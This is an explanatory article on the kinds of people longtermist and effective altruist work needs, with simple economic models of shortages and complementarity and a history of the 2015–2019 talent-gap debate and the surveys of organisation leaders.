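# Which kinds of people longtermist work needs: generalist researchers, engineers, community builders and others

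## The kinds of work involved, and what it means to be short of one

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The case for it starts from the idea that, if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live probably haven't been born yet, and some of what happens this century could help or harm all of them. Much longtermist work deals with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Two of its main concerns are engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work grew out of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and take the most effective ways of doing good. People in EA tend to think that career choice can be reasoned about and that it's possible to choose wrongly.

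They are also an odd mix. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a community with far more philosophers than the general population, plenty of software engineers and mathematicians, and too few people to run things, though this is an impression rather than a count. There is no particular reason to expect a small field that recruits through friends and university groups to get the people it needs in the right proportions, and its members have argued since about 2015 over which kind is missing.

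### What each kind of person does

Generalist researchers work across disciplines to figure out which questions matter and what to do about them. They spend most of the day reading, making rough estimates, writing and arguing over drafts. They might ask how likely a catastrophe is this century, or how a foundation should split its money between causes. Suppose a donor has $20 million to spend on protecting against engineered pandemics. A generalist researcher would have to work out whether stockpiling masks, detecting new pathogens earlier or producing vaccines faster would provide the most protection. They would need to know some epidemiology, engineering costs and history, without being an expert in any of them. The job is hard largely because often nobody has properly defined the question beforehand.

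Policy staff work in governments, legislatures and think tanks, where they turn research conclusions into something an official can act on. A biosecurity policy specialist might draft a rule requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check each order against a list of dangerous pathogens, then find out which agency has the authority to enforce it and what it would cost a small supplier. An AI policy specialist might prepare a legislator's aide for a hearing.

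Engineers build and maintain tools. In AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe), these are mostly software, such as a program that runs a language model through several thousand test conversations and logs every answer that misled the tester. In biosecurity, engineers might write software that sorts through genetic sequences from sewage and flags viruses nobody has catalogued. They also build hardware, such as ventilation and protective equipment.

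Community builders, usually called field-builders in AI safety, recruit, train and connect other people for the work. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes some recent examples from a three-month residency in Berkeley that the organisations Kairos and Constellation ran in 2026. Two of the residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, run a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Others support university groups or are compiling a directory of candidates for several organisations to share. A community builder in biosecurity could start a reading group at a medical school, notice who keeps turning up with good questions, and introduce those people to laboratories with openings.

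Operators run organisations or projects. They handle budgets, hiring, offices, events and law, and at a small organisation one person may handle all of it. Operations staff, in the words of 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, "enable everyone else in the organisation to focus on their core tasks". When a ten-person biosecurity group hires a virologist from abroad, the operator gets the visa, the lease on the laboratory and the insurance, and the virologist gets to do virology. Several of the Berkeley residents serve as chiefs of staff, a more senior version of the same work. (The residency calls its members "generalists", as many sources from 2026 do, and the word there covers operators and community builders. It does not mean generalist researchers, and the two are easy to mix up.)

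These kinds of work overlap. Many researchers write code, and the founder of a new organisation may do all five jobs. But the skills differ enough that a person who is excellent at one is often mediocre at another, and the argument about shortages depends only on that difference.

### What one more person adds

The marginal value of a kind of worker is what one more of them would add, given everyone already in the field. It can be low even for the most important work. Researchers might produce nearly all of a field's knowledge, and the field might still gain more from a second accountant than from a hundredth researcher.

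The usual reason is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find worse ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a research group that wants one economist, one biologist and one psychologist. A second economist would be useful, but much less so than the first.

Marginal value is the value of adding one more person to the field. Someone who takes an existing job may add less than that, because another applicant would have done part of the same work. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the work anyway. The standard example, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. By taking the job she saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon who would have saved many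 of the same patients.

It is hard to work out how much smaller the effect is. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero. It partly retracted this claim in the 2015 article and apologised, since the claim may have put readers off jobs at very good organisations. The article gave three reasons why nobody can infer the size of the effect from the surgeon's case. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, in which case the person is not replaceable at all. The top candidate may be much better than the runner-up. And the runner-up, once turned down, does something else, which may be just as useful.

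The third reason implies that when filling one vacancy opens another, the loss from someone leaving the field can be much larger than the difference between her and her immediate successor. Suppose there are two equally important posts and three candidates, who would produce 10, 8 and 3 units of good work. With the best two in post, the field gets 18 units. If the strongest candidate leaves for another career, the second-best takes her post and the weakest fills the other, so the field gets 8 + 3 = 11 units. The field loses 7 units, even though she would have produced only 2 more than her successor.

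How replaceable a recruit is depends on what the field is short of. When many good candidates compete for a few funded posts, each hire mostly displaces another candidate. When posts are unfilled because nobody suitable can be found, a new recruit displaces nobody and adds the full value of the work. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two organisations of ten staff that both want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million and has heard from several able people but cannot afford to hire them. The first is talent-constrained and the second is funding-constrained, though most real organisations fall somewhere between.

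80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, written in 2018 after that looser phrase had caused much confusion, gives a test for the first condition. An organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by doing so than by earning to give, that is, working elsewhere for high pay and donating. The test is usable, but 80,000 Hours itself points out a flaw. If one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser, and either hire would add the same value, the test rates the second organisation as more talent-constrained. This is only because good community organisers mostly could not earn the high pay that good operating officers could get in business, so they would have less to donate.

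### Complements and bottlenecks

In practice, these kinds of work depend on one another. 80,000 Hours observes that events draw no audience without marketing, and marketers have nothing to sell without events. Two kinds of work that make each other more productive are called complements, and the value of adding a person to one depends on how many people do the other.

An invented example shows how much more an extra worker can add in the scarcer role. Suppose a field has R researchers and E engineers, and its output is √(R × E), a standard form in economics that 80,000 Hours also uses for research and outreach. With 90 researchers and 10 engineers, the output is √900, or 30. Adding a researcher raises it to about 30.17, a gain of 0.17, while adding an engineer instead raises it to about 31.46, a gain of 1.46. The formula treats the two roles alike, so the engineer adds almost nine times as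 much only because engineers are scarcer. Even retraining one researcher as an engineer, without recruiting anyone, would raise output to about 31.29.

If the field instead has 50 of each, the same hundred people produce an output of 50, two-thirds more than before. One more person of either kind then adds about 0.5, so neither is scarce any longer.

How large the premium gets depends on how easily one kind of worker can stand in for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and the constant-elasticity production function lets it vary. With equal weight on the two kinds of work the function is

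Output = (½R^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Differentiate it with respect to each input, divide one result by the other, and nearly everything cancels. An engineer's marginal value, as a multiple of a researcher's, is

(R/E)^(1/σ).

As σ tends to 1, the function approaches the square-root formula above. The table applies the function to the same 90 researchers and 10 engineers. An even split of the hundred people would give an output of 50 in every row.

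| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output of 90 researchers and 10 engineers | Value of one more engineer, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 81 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | No finite value: another researcher adds nothing |

Suppose a field has ninety researchers and ten engineers. If any researcher could do an engineer's job just as well, the imbalance would do no harm, and it would make no sense to speak of a shortage of engineers. If each researcher needed their own engineer, eighty researchers would be idle. Real work lies somewhere between these extremes, and its position probably changes over time. A researcher cannot become a competent engineer in a few days but might within two years, so a shortage that looks severe this year can look mild over a decade.

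The assumption of equal weights matters as much as σ. Suppose the work needs far more thinking than building, so that output is R^0.9 × E^0.1. Then 90 researchers and 10 engineers are in balance, and one more of either adds the same amount. A headcount alone therefore cannot show that a field is short of anything. We also need to know how much of each kind of labor the work requires, which is much harder to establish.

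A bottleneck is the input whose increase would currently add most to a field's output, such as engineers in the first example. It can also be something other than a kind of person. 80,000 Hours' list of things a field can run short of includes money, new ideas, public awareness, political capital and coordination, as well as community building, operations, and leadership and management. An organisation may have funds and good applicants but be unable to expand because nobody has time to manage new hires.

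The arithmetic supports two points that 80,000 Hours also makes. First, being a bottleneck is a matter of degree. The ninety-first researcher in the example still adds something, and a person who would make a superb researcher but a hopeless engineer should not take up engineering because of the table. Second, a bottleneck eases as people respond to it. Adding ten engineers to the original ten cuts the multiple from 9 to 4.5. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier draw so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish between the best of them. Advice to train for a scarce role therefore depends on a forecast of how scarce it will be later, since training takes years and other people hear the same advice.

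All this assumes diminishing returns, and some work may not have them. If ten people on one problem achieve more than twice what five would, as can happen when a research group reaches a certain size, it may be better to put everyone into one activity and leave the other short. 80,000 Hours works through an example in which output equals the sum of the squares of the two inputs, and finds that everyone should do the same job.

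### When one weak step spoils the whole

The square-root formula counts heads and treats all engineers as equal. The economist Michael Kremer built a model about quality. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. He takes a product that requires n tasks and defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive that worker's performance of the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five. Leaving out capital, expected output is

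n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, a single low number drags down the entire product.

Ten people with a q of 0.95 keep about 60% of the maximum value. If one of them has a q of 0.5 instead, this drops to about 32%. Raising that person's q to 0.95 would recover 28 percentage points, while replacing one of the other nine with someone at 0.99 would recover only slightly more than one. If the other nine are at 0.7, raising the weakest member from 0.5 to 0.95 adds less than two points, so a weak member loses a team more value when the others are better. Kremer uses this to explain why firms with strong staff bid the most for more strong staff, and why secretaries at major law firms earn more than secretaries at small ones.

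For an organisation that works on existential risk, this is an argument for putting a very capable person in charge of operations, even if that person could also have done research. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality within a single chain of production, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A field can therefore have hundreds of applicants for its operations jobs and still be short of operations staff, if few of the applicants can be trusted with a task on which the rest of the work depends.

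The model fits some longtermist work closely. For example, a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens is only as safe as its most careless procedure. The model fits research as a whole much less well, because a bad paper does not destroy a good one, and a field may get most of its value from its few best results. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, another model of why some countries are so much richer than others, includes both effects. Trouble at any point in the production chain cuts output substantially when inputs are complements, and total output depends disproportionately on the most productive final goods when those goods substitute easily for one another. For longtermist work, it is plausible that weak links matter most within a project and stars matter most between projects. If so, the same field can need both reliable people and brilliant ones, for separate reasons.

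### Who should take which job

Knowing what a field lacks is not enough to decide who should supply it. Suppose, in another invented example, that Ana and Ben are to fill one research post and one organising post. Ana can produce 10 units of research or 8 of organising, while Ben can produce 6 of research or 2 of organising. Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she is better at research than at organising.

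If Ana does research and Ben organises, together they produce 10 units of research and 2 of organising. If they swap, they produce 6 of research and 8 of organising. The swap loses 4 units of research and gains 6 of organising, so it is worthwhile whenever a unit of organising is worth more than two-thirds of a unit of research. Ana should then organise, even though she is the better researcher. Ben has what economists call a comparative advantage in research, because he gives up little organising to do it.

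Whether a unit of organising is worth more than that two-thirds depends on which kind of worker is in short supply. If a field is full of researchers and has hardly anyone to organise them, it is worth far more, and Ana should clearly switch to organising. If the field has organisers with nothing to organise, it is worth less, and she should stay in research. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from animal welfare. Of two activists, the more experienced one also has a biology degree, so her comparative advantage is in research on meat replacements, and the less experienced one should campaign. But the essay adds that if the world had a surplus of such researchers and a shortage of campaigners, the biologist should campaign too.

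The reasoning in that example holds only if places are limited, or if something else creates diminishing returns or complementarity. If both posts could be research posts, and a unit of research were worth the same as a unit of organising, Ana and Ben should both do research and produce 16 units, against 14 for the best split. The reasoning also requires people to respond to each other's choices. If Ben will take the organising job whatever happens, Ana does more good in research than as a second organiser with nothing left to do. In an ordinary market, wages prompt this response, because scarce work pays more. 80,000 Hours doubts that anything similar happens in the world of doing good, so people have to find out by other means which work is scarce.

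Two people who know each other can compare their strengths directly. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn to give and help fund it. Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt had the higher earning potential, so Todd ran it. According to the guide, the answer would have been the same even if Todd, considered alone, could have done more good by earning. Greg Lewis, a doctor, reasoned in a similar way about a larger group. He had studied the direct impact of clinical medicine for 80,000 Hours and decided against it as his own route. Because few researchers in the community had medical training and pandemics were a pressing problem, he concluded that his advantage probably lay in research on biological risks.

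Most people cannot make the comparison so neatly, because they do not know who else is applying. Their friends are a poor sample to compare themselves with, since someone whose friends all program well may think the skill is common when it is scarce. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the hiring manager three things: how much the applicant would achieve in the role, how much the next-best candidate would achieve, and what that candidate would do if turned down. The hiring manager will also be guessing, especially about the third, but can at least see the other applications.

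## The claim of a general talent gap, 2015 to 2019

In November 2015, Benjamin Todd argued in the 80,000 Hours article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that effective altruists paid too much attention to money and too little to people, which he counted among their more serious mistakes. He thought too many of them were earning to give or raising funds, and too few were learning to do the work those funds were meant to pay for.

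Todd blamed the way the movement had started. Its founders asked how to spend money to do the most good, and its most successful organisation, GiveWell, recommended charities to donors. People therefore looked for, and found, places where money would help. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that 50–80% of people should earn to give in the long run. Its main example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which can absorb millions of dollars with only a couple of staff. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked the foundation precisely because it was short of money, not staff. If the post had started from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that he thought needed people much more than money, the same reasoning would have implied that most people should do direct work.

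By his definition, a cause is constrained by a particular type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. Some of his evidence was fairly direct. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added only $1 million because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Other evidence was weak. When 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors what yearly sum they would give up to gain an "especially good researcher", the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. But especially good researchers are rare by definition, so these answers are little guide to what an ordinary graduate would add.

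Todd conceded that it is harder to build a movement around a shortage of people than a shortage of money. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but a lawyer can't fill a shortage of virologists. Someone who is only partly committed can also donate 30% of their income, but can rarely do 30% of a job. Todd thought this was a reason to have started with money, but that it was time to move on.

### Money that arrived faster than people

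Todd expected the imbalance to grow. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, might eventually give away as much as $8 billion, but in 2015 it granted only several tens of millions of dollars a year. At a 5% return, $8 billion would earn $400 million a year, and spending the capital over 40 years would add another $200 million a year. Open Philanthropy seemed to plan to give hundreds of millions a year within a couple of years. Todd also estimated that people earning to give would increase their donations about tenfold over the same period, since many had only just started well-paid careers. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly.

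New money can turn a shortage of funding into a shortage of talent. Of the two organisations described earlier, the richer cannot find staff and the poorer cannot pay its applicants. If a donor gave the poorer one another $4 million a year, it could hire its applicants within months. If it then wanted more people, it would have the same trouble finding them as the richer one. According to 80,000 Hours, something like this happened from 2014, when large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, entered its priority areas. Demand for certain key positions jumped, and the supply of people able to fill them could not keep up.

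*Constraints on effective altruism* cites Vipul Naik, who suggested in 2014 that organisations complaining of a lack of talent might just be underpaying. 80,000 Hours replies that raising pay helps less and costs more than one might think. If an employer gives ten equally paid staff a 10% rise in order to attract an eleventh at the new rate, the rises add up to one full salary, so the new hire costs just over twice the old rate in total.

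Higher pay also does little to help employers find people they can trust. Todd imagined hiring computer scientists with no concern about existential risk to study the risks of AI. Their employer could hardly tell from day to day whether they were making progress, and the scientists might struggle to judge which questions mattered most. The employer may therefore want only people who already care about the problem, and money does not quickly produce more of them. This argument is plausible for open-ended research but much weaker for accounting, where an auditor can check the books.

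### Different causes were short of different things

Kat Woods (2018) thought the people arguing about money and talent were mostly describing different causes, and put rough numbers on each in *“EA” doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*.

| Cause | People missing | Money missing |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million |
| Animal rights | More than 100 | Depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |
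| AI | About 50 | Little |
| Organisations serving the movement itself | About 20 | From very little to a few million dollars |

Filling the poverty gap would take 1,720 people, each earning $100,000 a year and donating half. The figure of 20 in the last row is the sum of posted vacancies and a few charities that somebody might found. These counts aren't adjusted for the size of the field. One reader said that if only about 50 people worked on AI safety, a gap of 50 was large.

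The row on animals contradicts Todd, who in 2015 named factory farming as the main exception to his claim because it had many keen volunteers and too little money to hire them. Both may have been right at the time. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grants, said in September 2017 that money had been a tighter limit than talent until eighteen months or two years before, when Open Philanthropy and other donors arrived. Another of Woods's readers still blamed a lack of money. Most animal charities pay poorly, so the apparent shortage of people may be largely a shortage of money for salaries.

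Someone who cared mainly about existential risk could accept all this and keep most of Todd's conclusion, since Woods also thought that AI organisations needed people more than money. A reader pointed out one exception, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which works on AI among other risks and was short of funds. Todd made much the same argument in his reply to Woods, saying that, given how 80,000 Hours ranked the causes, committed people could generally do more through direct work than by earning to give.

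Another complaint was that the debate covered only organisations that call themselves effective altruist, which do a small part of the work. The world could use far more than ten extra people on poverty, and a student could train as a development economist without ever applying to a charity that GiveWell recommends. Similarly, a civil servant who tightens the rules on dangerous pathogens works on existential risk without filling a vacancy at an effective altruist organisation. 80,000 Hours itself later made this point, noting that academia, policy and relevant companies could absorb far more people than the movement's nonprofits.

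### The correction

80,000 Hours published its correction in November 2018. In April 2019 it added a notice to the 2015 article, warning that the article could mislead people who read it without the correction.

The main change was to stop speaking of talent in general. Work on AI, for example, lacked machine-learning researchers who understood safety, people able to run nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts who could take influential government posts. It also lacked researchers who could do "disentanglement", which roughly means working out what the questions are in a field where they are still unsettled. Todd's definition had referred to a specific talent X from the start, but the headline, which people are far more likely to remember, left out the X.

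When the missing skill is specific, most applicants can still be rejected despite the shortage. Employers often struggle to fill a post because so few people can do it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the field of growing meat from cells, which seemed to lack outstanding scientists and had little use for anyone else. It adds that a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an organisation with three times the usual acceptance rate would still reject at least 70%.

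The original title had also implied that an organisation must be short of either talent or funding, but not both. In a 2018 survey, several organisations reported being short of neither. Such an organisation may have nobody free to manage new staff, or no clear idea of what new staff would do. An organisation can also be short of both, if its plan is simple but requires many expensive specialists who are hard to find.

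Shortages can also change faster than people can train. Organisations tend to describe their needs for the next year or so, while people building skills are planning for roughly the next 5–20 years. The rush of good applicants mentioned earlier, for posts that had been hard to fill, took only a couple of years. The correction's own lists of missing skills can therefore go out of date too, and 80,000 Hours advised everyone to keep a backup plan.

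The correction kept the test that compares taking a job with earning to give, whose flaw can badly distort the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chief operating officer and the community organiser from the earlier example would each add $400,000 of value a year, and that a donated dollar counts as a dollar of value. If the operating officer could otherwise donate $300,000 and the organiser $20,000, the gap is $100,000 for the operating officer's organisation and $380,000 for the organiser's, although both lose the same value when the post is empty. If the operating officer could donate $500,000, her organisation would not count as talent-constrained, even if it had searched for a year without filling the post.

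Todd's 2015 definition works better in this case. It compares the worker's value with the salary, so if both jobs pay $80,000, the gap is $320,000 in each. The gaps differ again if the operating officer insists on what a business would pay her, but then she does cost more to hire.

### Twenty applications and no offer

The correction came too late for people who had spent 2018 applying for jobs. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant described applying for 20 positions in longtermism, movement building and grantmaking over twelve months without getting an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of the employers paid for any of it. The application to FHI's scholars programme alone took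 50 hours and ended in rejection after the second work test.

The applicant felt the message was "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you", although nobody had put it so bluntly. Not all twenty applications ended in rejection. The applicant abandoned three, one organisation decided not to hire anybody, and another never answered an unsolicited enquiry.

One person's bad year is weak evidence, and people who fail have more reason to write about their experience. Others who replied had done better. One got into the same FHI programme, and another spent about 70 hours on applications and took a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone else pointed out that academics may apply for 50 or more professorships. But the applicant knew several people with comparable records who had applied at least five times without success. Similar accounts kept appearing, including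 *On failing to get EA jobs* in 2024.

Open Philanthropy made hiring a major priority for 2018, and its search for generalist researchers lasted all year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Open Philanthropy invited seventeen applicants to a three-month paid trial, and twelve took part. It hired four of the twelve, plus one applicant who did well enough on the tests to skip the trial.

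This fits badly with the idea that posts stay empty because few people qualify. Open Philanthropy struggled to tell which candidates would do well. In most cases the hiring committee could not judge a candidate until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so nobody could show the candidates a finished example, and those who already knew certain ideas may have had an advantage on one of the tests. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool was strong but that his organisation's ability to assess and use it was weak. A strong résumé does not show that someone would have done the job well, and he only suspected that several rejected applicants could excel there later. Still, Open Philanthropy had both money and applicants, so it resembled neither of the two organisations in the example.

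### The argument that vetting was the limit

Toon Alfrink's *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) gave a more general explanation in the same month. Alfrink wrote that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of able people, and he estimated that at least 10–20 young organisations would gladly use the money to put those people to work. He knew at least five founders of such organisations. He thought the movement lacked people to vet the projects. Grantmakers had too few staff to assess unfamiliar founders, so they held off or gave to established organisations that needed the money less. One start-up had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not answered.

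Alfrink admitted that high standards might explain part of this and asked readers to prove him wrong, which some partly did. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports organisations that build the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on them. The fund supported perhaps a quarter of the applications, and about half were clearly too weak. A year later it was still getting only about twelve per round. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker said a shortage of vetting was only roughly the right diagnosis, because the easy grants had already been made and many of the remaining projects needed someone to sharpen a vague idea or help find a team. Another reader thought the main limit was the time of a few senior people, whose judgement everyone else wanted before endorsing anything complicated.

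How much vetting a funder needs depends on how bad a project it is willing to risk. It would need none if it funded everyone, and more vetting would not help if its standards were so high that no project met them. Alfrink thought the standards were too high, while the Open Philanthropy grantmaker suspected that lowering them would be bad for the world but could not easily explain why. Nobody in the exchange had figures to settle this.

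Even so, the grantmakers' replies and Muehlhauser's account point to much the same shortage, that of experienced people's attention. Every promising newcomer uses some of it, whether as an applicant, a trainee or a founder, so recruiting more newcomers without adding experienced staff makes each one less useful. In 2021 Alfrink proposed using less of this attention by starting with small grants and holding regular conversations, after which the funder could stop paying. By then other writers had blamed weak networks and a reluctance to take risks, and Agarwalla (2020) had compiled a list of such claims in *Collection of constraints in EA*.

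### Careers that do not start from a gap

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, thought that most students should not at first choose a career based on these supposed bottlenecks. In *The career and the community* (2019), he advised most effective altruists to spend at least their first few years building career capital, meaning skills, contacts, reputation and savings, often outside the movement's organisations. The best mentors for most skills are elsewhere, and people who return with a track record are easier to assess and need less supervision, which would ease the limits that Muehlhauser and Alfrink had described.

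He also feared that the correction, "skills-constrained", would mislead people much as "talent-constrained" had. He was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank, largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics worked. A student told to acquire a missing skill might neglect these other advantages.

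Ngo also did not expect more careful articles to fix the problem. The people who give career advice and funding mostly work at effective altruist organisations, and younger members admire them and want to stay around them. During his own job search, he had believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, an impression he got mostly from other students.

80,000 Hours told people who fit a current bottleneck to treat it as their first priority. Ngo would have sent most new graduates elsewhere, even if that left a vacancy open. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that some years of outside experience could make the same person more than ten times as valuable in many cases. If so, the gain would easily outweigh the delay. But he called the first guess very uninformed and the second very uncertain, and he accepted that people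 who leave may lose their commitment. The argument also depends on having enough time, since someone who spends ten years rising through a ministry can't use that seniority to help with a decision made in the fifth year.

In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a founder of GiveWell, recommended that people build an "aptitude" that suits them, such as running organisations, explaining ideas to a new audience or researching the main longtermist questions, and then look for ways to use it. He contrasted this with following a "path" towards a particular role in a particular cause, rather than with filling shortages. He argued that it is largely luck whether a path has a job open when someone wants it, so people can spend a long time on one without learning whether they suit it, whereas they can test an aptitude almost anywhere. An aspiring manager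 can look at promotions and references from an ordinary company, and he guessed that someone with an excellent fit for longtermist research could show it in about a year of full-time independent work. He warned that none of this guarantees a longtermist job, because there were few of them.

*Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the same year, overstates the difference between his perspective and 80,000 Hours' when it presents them as very different. He listed only aptitudes that seemed useful for longtermist goals, so he had already made a judgement about need before anyone considered their strengths. He also wanted people to use 80,000 Hours' approach alongside his.

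The two approaches lead to different choices in a case like Ana's. She is a better researcher than organiser, but she should organise if organisers are scarce enough. If she goes by aptitude, she will do research and Ben will do the organising badly. But to give up research sensibly, she has to know that organisers are scarce and will still be scarce once she has learned the job. Shortages can change quickly. According to Bollard, animal charities went from lacking money to lacking people in about two years.

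## What leaders said they lacked, and what they would pay for a hire

Since 2016, 80,000 Hours and others have surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations to find out which work is scarce. They have asked which skills the organisations lack and, more unusually, how much money would make up for losing a recent hire. Many of the figures in the debate over talent gaps came from these surveys.

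Most respondents attended the same invitation-only annual meeting. It began as the Leaders Forum in 2016, became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and has been the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022, according to *Leaders Forum*, a reference page on the movement's online forum. ("Meta" organisations serve the movement itself instead of working on one problem.) The organisers have surveyed attendees every time but published only some of the results. The 2024 results seem to be the latest published.

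### Who answered

The earliest results are in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), which covers 16 organisations in August 2016. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a longer survey from a year later, answered by 38 people, most of them at the forum in Oakland. In June 2018, 80,000 Hours put most of the same questions to a similar group. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that 37 people answered and 18 did not.

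These samples leaned towards longtermism but included people working on other causes. In 2018, ten respondents worked on the long-term future, eight on research into priorities and similar questions, seven on building the movement, four on animal welfare and two on poverty. Open Philanthropy had four respondents, while many organisations had only one. 80,000 Hours had tried weighting the 2017 answers by each organisation's budget, but found that it made little difference and dropped the weighting. In 2019, 33 of the 56 people invited responded, and a reply under *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* concedes that the event skewed longtermist and did not represent the wider movement.

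*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports responses from 25 attendees, who had thirty minutes during the event to complete the survey. The organisers had chosen attendees largely for their involvement in the movement's branding and funding. Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism also emailed a shorter version to a wider set of organisations, but only seven people replied, possibly because many of the emails went to junk folders.

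### The skills they wanted

In 2018 respondents could pick up to six kinds of talent that their own organisation would need more of in the next five years, and up to six for the movement as a whole. In 2024 respondents instead rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill across the movement. The table gives the number of votes in 2017 and 2018.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Movement, 2018 | Movement, 2024 |
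|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and strategy | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 6.8, the highest rating |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 | High |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 | Fairly close agreement on its value |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 | Among the lower ratings |
| Working out what matters most | 20 | 21 | 10 | 15 | Good judgement high, rated as a trait |
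| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 | High |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 | Technical skills mostly lower |
| Movement building and public figures | 8 | 14 | 5 | 8 | Media and public engagement high |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Among the lower ratings |
| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.0, the lowest rating |

The two columns for 2018 differ most on policy experts. Only 7 respondents wanted more of them for their own organisation, but 23 thought the movement needed them, the highest count for any skill. These answers can both be right, because a charity that evaluates other charities has little use for a specialist in pathogen regulation, even if its director thinks the world badly needs one. Most employers of policy experts are outside the movement, and hardly any of them took part in the survey. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents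 wanted people to enter government, do policy work at outside organisations or found new ones.

The movement column is also weaker evidence. Leaders know their own vacancies and have read the applications, but they have to judge the needs of the whole movement by impression, and partly by what other leaders say. Policy experts had also come top in 2017, again with 23 votes, and 80,000 Hours had published that result before it asked again. It suspected that the 2017 results had influenced the 2018 answers about money, and they could just as easily have influenced the answers about the movement's needs. Few of the 23 leaders who wanted more policy experts in the movement had a job to offer a student who trained in policy because of the survey.

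In 2018, respondents wanted some kinds of people for their own organisation that nobody named as a need of the movement. Six wanted web developers, and seven wanted people who were extremely enthusiastic about working on existential risk. A director may need someone to rebuild a website without believing that web developers are scarce.

Philosophers came last in 2018, with two votes when leaders considered their own organisations' needs and none when they considered the movement's. 80,000 Hours attributed this to a glut of philosophy graduates in the community, so the ranking reflects the low value of adding another philosopher, not a low opinion of philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was still hiring philosophers in 2017. Web developers also ranked low in 2018, but in 2016 seven of the 16 organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed were looking for them, the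 same number as were looking for managers.

These counts show how widespread a need is but not how strong it is. A vote for a useful office manager counts the same as a vote for a research director without whom a project will close, so a skill that every organisation needs a little of can outrank one that three organisations need desperately. The drop from 20 to 10 votes for working out what matters most may also partly reflect a change in wording. In 2017 the option read "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important". In 2018 it became "the hustle" to set the right priorities, with broad knowledge and forecasting as separate options.

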